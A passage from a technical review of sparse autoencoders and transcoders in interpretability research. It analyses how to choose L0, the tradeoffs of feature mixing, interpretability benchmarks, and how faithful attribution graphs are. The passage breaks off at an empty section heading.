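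To test the effect of a wrong $k$, Song and colleagues generated data with 40 concepts in 8 dimensions, with exactly 8 present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 40 features at values of $k$ from 2 to 16, with five runs at each. The match between learned and true directions peaked at $k = 8$. It fell sharply at lower values and more gently at higher ones, the same asymmetry that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. When the true number is uncertain, Song and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between 1.2 and 1.5 times the best estimate.

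The choice of 8 dimensions weakens this experiment. Almost any 8 of the learned directions can combine to form any vector in 8 dimensions, so $k = 8$ is special whatever the number of concepts. The spark condition guarantees that a sparse code in 8 dimensions is unique only up to 4 active directions. A test with 8 concepts in, say, 50 dimensions would show whether the peak depends on the number of concepts or the number of dimensions.

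On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the two methods disagree about the best L0:

| Criterion | Training method | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest decoder similarity (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | BatchTopK | about 200 |
| Lowest decoder similarity (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | JumpReLU | about 250–300 |
| Highest agreement between runs (Song and colleagues) | TopK | 80 |
| Highest agreement between runs (Song and colleagues) | BatchTopK | 80 |
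| Highest agreement between runs (Song and colleagues) | JumpReLU | 40 |

Song and colleagues tried only L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, which is a coarse grid but includes values close to 200. They also used 65,536 features, which makes the disagreement harder to explain, because a wider dictionary should need a higher L0, not a lower one. On Pythia-160M, another small language model, agreement for TopK was highest at 20, the lowest value they tried, so the real peak could be lower still.

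One likely reason for the gap is that agreement between runs does not detect hedging well. Hedging follows from the data and the loss, so two runs with the same low L0 may learn the same mixtures. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction can indicate that $k$ is too small. Agreement is better at detecting too high an L0, because spare active features allow runs to learn different, equally good dictionaries. It could therefore bias the choice towards low values, just as sparse probing could bias it towards high ones.

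Agreement also depends on things other than $k$. In the Pythia SAEs, the rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Changing $k$ changes how often features are active, so it could alter the score even if feature quality stayed the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cites recent work that found that the features that differ between runs carry little signal and lie in small subspaces that do reappear. Two runs may therefore learn the same subspace but different axes within it, as we would expect for something like the ring of months, where no single set of axes is the right one.

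### Does a language model have a true L0?

All these toy models have a definite list of concepts, each with one direction and each either present or absent. A language model's concepts may be harder to count. A token in a sentence about sparrows might involve one concept, or three if "bird" and "animal" count separately. The months are represented in a plane, so one month might need two active features even though it is a single concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to linear concepts, and the "true L0" has no clear definition yet for nonlinear ones.

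Even when the concepts can be counted, the best L0 depends on the width of the dictionary. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 features for the 50 concepts, they expected it to learn the 25 most common concepts, which have a combined L0 of 7.6. The features were cleanest near that value rather than near 11, although some mixing remained because the dictionary was too narrow. Any real dictionary probably has fewer features than the model has concepts, so a correct L0, if one exists, depends on both the model and the width.

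*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies such as animals and birds. The true L0 is 34, but an L0 of about 25 worked well for most SAEs with 4,096 features. No SAE fully recovered the concepts at any L0. Raising L0 made features miss fewer occurrences of their concepts but also activate more often when those concepts were absent. The best L0 in this setting therefore depends partly on which of these mistakes matters more, so a trade-off remains even when the true L0 is known.

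Choosing the correct L0 and width does not guarantee correct features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, an average of 20 present at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other methods 7–9%, almost all of them common concepts.

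The task is hard, since Donoho and Tanner's formula puts the limit for typical codes of this size at about 14 active directions. In the easier case, where concepts occurred independently, about 44% of inputs had more than 20 concepts, so TopK often had to leave some out, but it still learned nearly every direction. The pressure to hedge by mixing concepts can evidently be too weak to do much harm, at least when no two concepts occur together especially often.

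A single L0 may not suit every feature in a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from Gemma's layer 12 onto the decoder vectors of their SAEs. If each decoder vector represents a single feature, most of these projections should be close to zero. At an L0 of 750, the projections clustered more tightly around zero than at 200, but a second group of large projections appeared. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU's per-feature thresholds can partly adapt to this, which may be why its probing scores held up better than BatchTopK's at high L0.

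### Transcoders

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only SAEs, as did Song and colleagues, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on transcoders. The argument for hedging should still apply to them. A transcoder also minimises squared error with a limited number of active features, so tilting a decoder vector towards an output that this limit often excludes reduces the loss, even if the encoder stays the same.

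The figure of 200 does not carry over to MLP outputs, however. It comes from the residual stream, which contains the output of all earlier layers, and the output of a single MLP block may well contain fewer concepts. Ameisen and colleagues' L0 of 88 for an 18-layer model averages about five active features per layer, but without a measurement for MLP outputs we can't tell whether five is too few.

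If too few features were active, attribution graphs would contain false edges. Suppose a transcoder feature has a tilt of 0.1 towards a second concept and an activation of 3. It writes about 0.3 of the second concept, even on prompts where that concept is absent. A later feature that reads the second concept receives this 0.3 as a direct contribution, so the graph shows a connection that the original model does not have. The error node for the earlier layer carries the opposite amount, so the total is correct, but a researcher who follows only the edges between features would not see the correction.

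## The cost of requiring one concept per feature

Mixed features can put false edges into an attribution graph, so a researcher might insist on *monosemantic* features, which each stand for one concept. But when only a few features can be active, mixing concepts lowers the error, so avoiding it means a larger error or more active features. Mencattini and colleagues try to work out how large these increases are by treating polysemanticity as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion.

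### The model from image compression

Image compression has a similar problem. At low bit rates, the reconstruction with the lowest squared error is usually blurred because it averages over the possible originals. To prevent this, Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a second constraint to Shannon's rate-distortion function. It requires the distribution of reconstructions to be close to that of real images, a property they call *perception*. They proved that, under mild conditions, requiring an exact match raises the rate-distortion curve somewhere. They also proved that an exact match never requires more than twice the squared error at the same rate.

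*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives a formula for the error in compressing a Gaussian source when the output must have the same distribution as the source. At zero bits this requirement doubles the error, but at one bit it raises the error only from 25% to 26.8% of the variance. The encoder can stay the same, because scaling up the decoder's output restores the missing variance. But no similar adjustment would make a feature that mixes several concepts represent only one.

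### Measuring polysemanticity

To define the third axis, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the true concept directions $v_\ell$ are known. For a dictionary with $m$ features and decoder vectors $d_i$, their measure is

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(1-\max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Bigr).$$

The same definition applies to the encoder vectors. A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0. If the concepts are at right angles, an equal mixture of two contributes 0.5 and an equal mixture of ten contributes 0.9. Slight mixing contributes little, and the tilt of 0.1 that produced a false edge in the earlier transcoder example would contribute only 0.01. $P$ also doesn't measure coverage, so a dictionary whose features all point along the same concept gets a perfect score of 0.

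The *rate-distortion-polysemanticity function* is the smallest L0 that meets a limit on the error and a limit on $P$:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\,\{\,L_0(\theta) \;:\; D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over a class of SAEs, such as all those of a given width, and $D(\theta)$ is the mean squared error.

Their first theorem states that $R^*$ never rises when $P_0$ is relaxed. This follows from the definition alone, because a looser limit excludes no dictionary that the tighter one allowed, so the minimum cannot rise. The same argument works for any $P$, even one unrelated to monosemanticity, such as the length of the first decoder vector. The theorem also holds if requiring monosemanticity doesn't raise $R^*$ at all, so it does not show that there is a tradeoff. Blau and Michaeli's monotonicity result has the same limitation, but they went on to prove that the two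 curves differ. For SAEs, any proof of a tradeoff has to come from the later results.

### The price in active features

The later results use a simplified model in which the concepts are at right angles to each other, each concept has strength 1 when present, and the SAE has no biases. Each feature outputs one concept or the sum of several, always at full strength.

In this model, a monosemantic dictionary has two options for every concept in an input. It can write the concept, which takes one active feature and leaves no error, or omit it, which takes no feature and leaves an error of 1. Error and active features therefore add up to the number of concepts present. Averaging over inputs gives

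$$D + L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of active concepts}].$$

Every monosemantic dictionary lies on this straight line, whichever concepts it covers. For almost any weight on error, the best operating point is at one end of the line, so the dictionary should encode either every concept it covers or none. The same is true of the straight rate-distortion curve of very sparse data.

Mixed dictionaries can fall below the line, because a feature that writes two concepts removes two units of error at once. Let $D_k$ be the lowest error that any dictionary can reach with at most $k$ active features. By the identity, a monosemantic dictionary that does as well needs at least

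$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of active concepts}] - D_k$$

active features. The theorem that Mencattini and colleagues state is slightly stronger, because only certain errors are attainable. It also concludes that the required number exceeds $k$, but that part restates an assumption of the theorem, namely that no monosemantic dictionary with $k$ or fewer active features does as well. The useful part is the size of the gap, which depends on how many concepts inputs contain and how well mixed features can exploit their combinations.

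### Three concepts and two features

When features write whole concepts, the squared error is also easy to count. Let $S$ be the set of concepts in the input and $\hat S$ the set in the reconstruction. The error is the size of their *symmetric difference*, the number of concepts missed plus the number wrongly added:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,|S| + |\hat S| - 2\,|S\cap\hat S|\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\,|S \,\triangle\, \hat S|$$

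Mencattini and colleagues apply this to three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and a dictionary with only two features, both of which can be active. One option is to represent $j$ and $k$ separately and drop $i$. The other is to give $i$ and $j$ a joint feature, which writes both when both are present, and keep a feature for $k$. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are present, and so on. Switching to the joint feature reduces the error by

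$$(p_{ij} + p_{ijk}) - (p_j + p_{jk}).$$

Suppose $p_{ij} = 0.20$, $p_j = 0.05$ and the other terms are zero. The joint feature then lowers the error by 0.15. The comparison is fair only if $k$ occurs on at least 20% of inputs, since otherwise a monosemantic dictionary would have a lower error if it dropped $k$ instead of $i$. The table assumes that $k$ occurs on 30% of inputs, always alone.

| Input | Frequency | Error with features for $j$ and $k$ | Error with features for $i+j$ and $k$ |
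|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ and $j$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| $j$ alone | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.20** | **0.05** |
| **L0** | | **0.55** | **0.50** |

The joint feature reduces both the error and L0. The monosemantic dictionary's error and L0 add up to 0.75, the average number of concepts per input, while the mixed dictionary's add up to 0.55. No monosemantic dictionary with two features can match the mixed one at any L0, because it has to drop a concept, and even the rarest occurs on 20% of inputs. With a third feature, the monosemantic dictionary reaches zero error at an L0 of 0.75.

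Requiring perceptual quality can at most double the error, but requiring one concept per feature has no such limit. If $j$ never occurred without $i$, the joint feature would leave no error, while the monosemantic pair would still have an error of 0.20.

An ordinary SAE can gain even more from mixing, because it can vary a feature's strength. When $j$ appears alone, the SAE can activate the joint feature at half strength, which leaves an error of 0.5 instead of 1. The average error falls to 0.025 at an L0 of 0.55, the same L0 as the monosemantic pair.

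A low limit on active features can also make splitting worthwhile. Suppose that $j$ and $k$ occur together on 30% of inputs, $j$ alone on 10%, $k$ alone on 5% and $i$ alone on 3%. If only one feature can be active, the best monosemantic pair has an error of 0.33. A feature for "$j$ and $k$" and another for "$j$ alone" reduce the error to 0.08. But if two features can be active, separate features for $j$ and $k$ reduce it further, to 0.03. Mencattini and colleagues also list conditions under which splitting would help with two active features, but these conditions cannot hold when splitting is compared with the best monosemantic pair.

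The penalty for requiring one concept per feature also depends on whether the rate is measured by L0 or by description length. In the earlier example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, adding a feature for the combination of two independent concepts lowered L0 slightly but lengthened the description. Keeping the features monosemantic therefore required slightly more active features but no more bits.

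### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Earlier work, including *Feature Hedging*, attributed this kind of mixing to correlation between concepts. Mencattini and colleagues argue that joint occurrence causes it, because their inequalities contain the probabilities of combinations of concepts, with no comparison to chance. They mention a counterexample but don't include it, though one is easy to construct.

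In the two-feature case, the joint feature helps exactly when $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. If all three concepts occur independently on 60% of inputs, a joint feature reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.48, even though the correlation is zero. If each concept instead occurs on 10% of inputs, and $i$ and $j$ occur together on 4%, their correlation is 0.33, but a joint feature raises the error from 0.10 to 0.12.

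The distinction matters less for rare concepts, and most concepts in language are rare. If $i$ occurs on 1% of inputs, it must be very strongly correlated with $j$ to occur on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$, because it would have to be over 50 times as common on those inputs as it is overall.

The assumption that the SAE has no biases matters more. Suppose a dictionary has a feature that is active whenever concept 1 is present, but no feature for concept 2. Without a bias, the feature's tilt towards concept 2 that minimises the error is the probability of concept 2 when concept 1 is present. With a decoder bias, which adds a fixed vector to every reconstruction, it is that probability minus the probability of concept 2 when concept 1 is absent. The table applies this to three cases that *Feature Hedging* tested.

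| Case | Concept 2 when 1 is present | Concept 2 when 1 is absent | Best tilt without a bias | Best tilt with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The SAEs in those tests had biases, and the results match the last column in sign. When the concepts were independent, the feature had no component of concept 2, and the bias absorbed that concept with a strength of 0.2. When the correlation was negative, the feature gained a negative component of concept 2, which joint occurrence alone cannot explain. When the correlation was positive, the feature gained a positive component unless the L1 penalty was high. Since most SAEs have a decoder bias, correlation seems to explain their mixed features better than joint occurrence does.

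A fixed limit on active features complicates this a little. Under TopK, each active feature takes up one of the $k$ places, so when one concept is present, another is more likely to be left out. This links even independent concepts, and a bias cannot correct for the link. BatchTopK applies its limit across the whole batch, which makes the link very weak. This may be why uncorrelated concepts did not mix in the earlier five-concept experiment.

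### A synthetic sweep

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in 6 dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts active per sample. They varied $k$ from 1 to 8 and the weight of a penalty on polysemanticity from 0 to 100, with 7 random seeds. They report that tightening the limit on any one of L0, error and $P$ worsened the best achievable combinations of the other two.

The direction of this result was almost guaranteed. Each frontier shows the best runs within a limit, and a tighter limit leaves fewer runs to choose from, so the nested-set argument applies to the plots as well. Only the size of the shift is informative, and it is hard to interpret in this setting. If the concepts occurred independently, only about 12% of samples would contain more than one, so even $k = 1$ would usually be enough to give each concept its own feature. Much of the difficulty probably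 comes from fitting 20 directions into 6 dimensions, which also violates the identity's assumption that the directions are at right angles. This crowding also narrows the range of $P$. If the concept directions were random, even a random feature would have a $P$ of only about 0.4, because some concept would always be nearby.

A smaller run gives more direct evidence that training itself favours mixing. An SAE with three features, two of them active, started nearly monosemantic on data with four concepts. During training, its features rotated away from the concepts, and the error fell below what any monosemantic dictionary could reach at the same L0.

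### An audit of interpretability measures

Researchers cannot compute $P$ for a language model because its concepts are unknown, so they use substitute measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected many of these into a standard suite and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues used the published scores to test whether nine of the measures behave as $P$ should.

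Their test considers every pair of SAEs in which one has an L0 and an error that are both at least as low as the other's, and at least one of them lower. They reason that this SAE is under tighter limits and should be more polysemantic. A measure violates the test when it rates the same SAE as less polysemantic. Random scores would do so about half of the time. The results are for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B:

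| Measure | What it tests | Violation rate, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a language model's description of a feature predicts when it is active | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and little else | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Disentanglement | Whether editing features changes one fact about something and spares the others | 0.73 | 0.86 |
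| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few features removes a classifier's bias | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off features harms one classifier but not related ones | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Isolation | Whether the other facts survive an edit | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Absorption | Whether specific features take over cases from a general one | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | Whether several features share one concept | 0.44 | 0.41 |
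| Sparse Probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a property | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common measure clearly tracks polysemanticity and that AutoInterp, the most expensive, is the furthest off. But the theorem does not support this test, because it concerns the *lowest* $P$ that any dictionary can reach within given limits, whereas the test compares the scores of particular trained dictionaries. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, the second is not on the frontier of error against L0. The theorem does not determine whether the second SAE gained cleaner features in exchange or is just a worse dictionary.

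Width makes the problem worse. Among fully trained TopK SAEs of the same width, error should fall as L0 rises, so few pairs would qualify for the test. Most qualifying pairs probably come from different widths, or from different stages of training if the data include Karvonen and colleagues' checkpoints. A wider SAE usually has a lower error at the same L0, so the test requires it to be more polysemantic, but the evidence suggests it is less so. *Feature Hedging* measured mixing by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and checking how far the old features moved along the new directions. Mixing was much greater in narrow SAEs than in wide ones, although it was still present at 65,536 features.

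This may explain AutoInterp's result. Karvonen and colleagues found that its scores rise with width in every type of SAE they tested and are often higher at low L0. If wider SAEs have cleaner features, AutoInterp ranks them correctly, but the test counts each correct ranking as a violation.

Even the true $P$ might fail. In the 50-concept experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every concept, while one with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them. If the sparser SAE's error was no higher, this pair would count as a violation by $P$. Computing the violation rate of $P$ across many SAEs trained on known concepts would show whether the test can be trusted.

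In synthetic tests, Chanin found sparse probing to be the most reliable benchmark. Those tests support its good result on TopK but not its poor result on ReLU. In the same tests, targeted probe perturbation scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with how well features matched the true concepts. Spurious correlation removal scored a dictionary made of the true concepts below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin could not test AutoInterp on synthetic data because it needs real text, so the case against it rests only on the audit.

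### Choosing an operating point with three quantities

The audit's problems do not affect the main point of the toy model, which is that every dictionary on the frontier of error against L0 may be polysemantic, so that moving along the frontier exchanges one mixed dictionary for another. In the simplified model, mixing stops reducing the error once every concept has its own feature and $k$ is at least the largest number of concepts in any input. This fits the claim that L0 has a correct value, at least when the dictionary is wide enough. Dictionaries for language models are probably too narrow for that, so mixing probably still reduces the error somewhat at every L0. Width may also matter more than L0. In the *Feature Hedging* experiments, very low L0 increased mixing in BatchTopK SAEs, but far less than a narrow dictionary did.

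Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing polysemanticity without increasing error or L0 requires different training data, because the tradeoff depends on how often concepts occur together. Architecture can still affect which of the three gets worse. *Matryoshka* SAEs, for example, train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages general features in the smallest part. At L0 values of 40 to 200, Karvonen and colleagues found that they had slightly worse reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK but the best scores on five of eight measures. Two of those five are the measures that Chanin found unreliable. Stronger evidence comes from the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known concepts, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the concepts best despite poor reconstruction. On a plot of error against L0, they would look like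 the wrong choice. *Feature Hedging* found that they still mix concepts, because their nested parts behave like narrow SAEs and hedge more.

Nobody can calculate how much error or how many active features monosemanticity adds for a language model, because that depends on how often concepts occur together, and nobody has listed the concepts. Treating monosemanticity as a third quantity also gives the researcher a second weight to choose. The first weight sets how much error one more active feature should remove, and the second sets how much extra error or how many extra features to accept for a cleaner dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues found that low L0 often helps human interpretability, while high L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, but advise against combining the measures into a single score because the weights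 would be arbitrary.

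## Attribution graphs from Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders

A dictionary's L0 and error carry over to every attribution graph built from it. Ameisen and colleagues set the sparsity differently for the 18-layer model (L0 of 88, error of about 11.5%) and for Claude 3.5 Haiku (L0 of 235, error of 21.7%). For the 18-layer model, they kept the sparsity coefficient constant as they enlarged the dictionary to 10 million features, and error fell while L0 stayed about the same. For Haiku, a constant coefficient made L0 rise with dictionary size, so they raised the coefficient for larger dictionaries, up to 30 million features, and both L0 and error fell.

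One of their examples shows where the remaining error ends up. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The published circuit has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". In the full graph, one feature that promotes "DA" receives its two strongest inputs from a "Digital" feature (0.098) and an "Analytics" feature (0.083). The third strongest (0.071) comes from an error node in layer 12, so it can't be traced any further back. The simplified diagram of the circuit omits this node.

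An average error also hides large differences between prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused, but the graph could not show which parts of the request triggered the refusal.

### An exact match by construction

The corrected copy that researchers make for each prompt is called the *local replacement model*. For a single layer and token, its MLP output is

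$$\tilde{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x) + (y_p - \hat{y}_p),$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the transcoder's reconstruction from the current residual stream $x$. The bracket is the reconstruction error on prompt $p$, which stays fixed. On the prompt itself, the two reconstructions cancel and leave the true output $y_p$. If something earlier in the network changes, the reconstruction changes with it but the correction does not.

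Suppose the original block computes $x^2$ and the prompt gives $x = 3$. One substitute computes $2x$, which leaves an error of 3, and another computes $3x$, which leaves none. With the errors added back, both substitutes output 9, as the original does. If $x$ changes to 4 and the errors stay fixed, the original outputs 16, but the substitutes output 11 and 12. So neither a matching output nor a reconstruction error of zero shows that a substitute works like the original.

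Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how well the replacement and original models agree when something inside them changes. Training limits the divergence somewhat, because a transcoder must match the MLP output at every layer over a wide range of text, not just the final prediction.

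Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain how those patterns form, whatever the L0. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why the model attended to it. In simpler models, an attention head finds the name by attending to what followed the previous "Aunt".

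### Influence, completeness and replacement

To measure how much of a graph the features account for, Ameisen and colleagues first calculate how strongly each node influences the output:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node.
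3. Add up the paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and each entry of the *influence matrix* $B$ is the total strength of all paths between two nodes. If the graph has several candidate outputs, their rows of $B$ are averaged, weighted by probability.

This example uses a graph with five nodes, which is small enough to work through by hand. The nodes are a token $T$, two features $F$ and $G$, an error node $R$ and an output $O$.

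| Receiving node | Incoming edge weights | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 4 from $T$ | 1 from $T$ |
| $G$ | 3 from $F$, −1 from $R$ | 0.75 from $F$, 0.25 from $R$ |
| $O$ | 3 from $G$, 1 from $F$, 1 from $R$ | 0.6 from $G$, 0.2 from $F$, 0.2 from $R$ |

The influence of $G$ on the output is 0.6. $F$ has a direct edge of 0.2 and a path through $G$ that contributes $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, so its total influence is 0.65. $T$ acts only through $F$, so its influence is also 0.65. The error node's influence is $0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.35$.

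The *replacement score* is the share of total path strength that runs from tokens to outputs through features, rather than starting at an error node. Here it is $0.65/(0.65 + 0.35)$, or 65%.

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the share that comes from tokens and features, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1:

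$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.65 \times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.65} \approx 84\%$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. If every node received a fraction $q$ of its input from tokens and features, completeness would be $q$, but only a fraction $q^n$ of paths with $n$ edges would avoid error nodes. Long paths therefore lower the replacement score even when each step is well explained. Both scores ignore signs, so an error node that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that excites it.

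A dictionary with lower reconstruction error does not always score better. In a 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested per-layer transcoders with a *skip connection*, an extra linear map from input to output that does not count towards L0. On GPT-2, this lowered the error at a given L0 but did not improve the replacement score, perhaps because the map passes on errors from earlier layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in graphs of whole conversations. A dictionary trained on both single tokens and whole turns scored better than a per-token dictionary whose features the researchers combined afterwards, although its per-token error was slightly higher (16.7% against 16.2%).

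### Pruning as a second operating point

A graph with about a hundred active features per token is still too large to read, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98% of the influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

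They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep graphs readable. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making these graphs, lets users choose their own thresholds. Its example keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

Ameisen and colleagues give results for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much each additional node contributes compared with the row above.

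| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness | Gain per extra node (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in these completeness scores. In the five-node example, pruning $G$ would leave only the direct edge from $F$ to the output and lower the replacement score from 65% to 20%.

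Setting the threshold involves the same problem as setting the sparsity coefficient, because someone has to decide how much completeness one more node should add to be worth including. On this prompt, there is a fair case against going from 137 nodes to 236, since the 99 extra nodes add only four points. The choice between 27, 55 and 137 nodes depends on how much a reader can take in.

The two kinds of sparsity also interact. Lindsey and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 at several L0 values, pruned the graphs by different amounts and compared replacement scores at equal final sizes. Results were poor when they relied entirely on training-time sparsity or too heavily on pruning. They estimate that the L0 in training should be 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph. The 18-layer dictionary is near the top of this range, since pruning reduces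 its 88 features per token to about nine.

This is one of the few quantitative rules for choosing L0, and it makes sense because pruning ranks features by their effect on the output a researcher wants to explain, whereas training selects them before that output is known. The rule also favours a higher L0, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that too few active features cause mixing. But it takes the size of the final graph as given and uses the replacement score to measure the result, so it is only as reliable as that score.

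Pruned graphs still contain many similar features, which researchers group by hand into *supernodes*. For example, three features in the "DAG" graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. Larger dictionaries require more grouping. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would give broader features but leave more of the computation in error nodes.

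### Shorter paths in cross-layer graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also made graphs with per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. Both kinds of dictionary had 10 million features in total. The path lengths and the scores come from different example prompts:

| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | A capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
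| Completeness | A patent-office phrase ending in "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | The same phrase | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is almost the same for both graphs, so the cross-layer graph does not explain individual steps much better. Its higher replacement score seems to come mostly from having shorter paths. The approximation $q^n$ gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer graph and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer graph, both close to the measured replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

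Whether fewer steps are an improvement depends on what the missing ones did. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in layer 1. If the later features only repeat the first, little is lost. This is plausible because in many models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a layer has to amplify old information to keep it from becoming too small relative to the rest.

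But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

### Perturbation tests

Researchers check a circuit by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. In one example, Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer kept its approximate size, but its last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 fit this pattern less well, giving 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would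 suggest.

Such tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes at once, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

In a more systematic test, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Part of this agreement may come from the method, because a direct edge is almost certain to pass such a test when attention is frozen. Agreement on effects that run through several features would be stronger evidence, but a single correlation does not separate these effects from direct ones.

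Ameisen and colleagues then made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from direction, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 has a normalised squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even when it is scaled perfectly. The gap widened considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of a circuit is more trustworthy than a long chain.

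Larger dictionaries did slightly worse at matching the direction of the original model's responses, and clearly worse at matching their size over several layers. But they had lower reconstruction error, higher replacement scores, and features that were easier for a language model to interpret. Someone choosing a dictionary by those measures would pick the largest, although it follows the original model's responses a little less closely. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the error in response size. L0 stayed roughly constant across these dictionaries, so the comparison gives little evidence about how L0 affects faithfulness.

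Per-layer transcoders were about as faithful in direction as cross-layer transcoders. Their responses had a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster.

### How sparsity can hide intermediate steps

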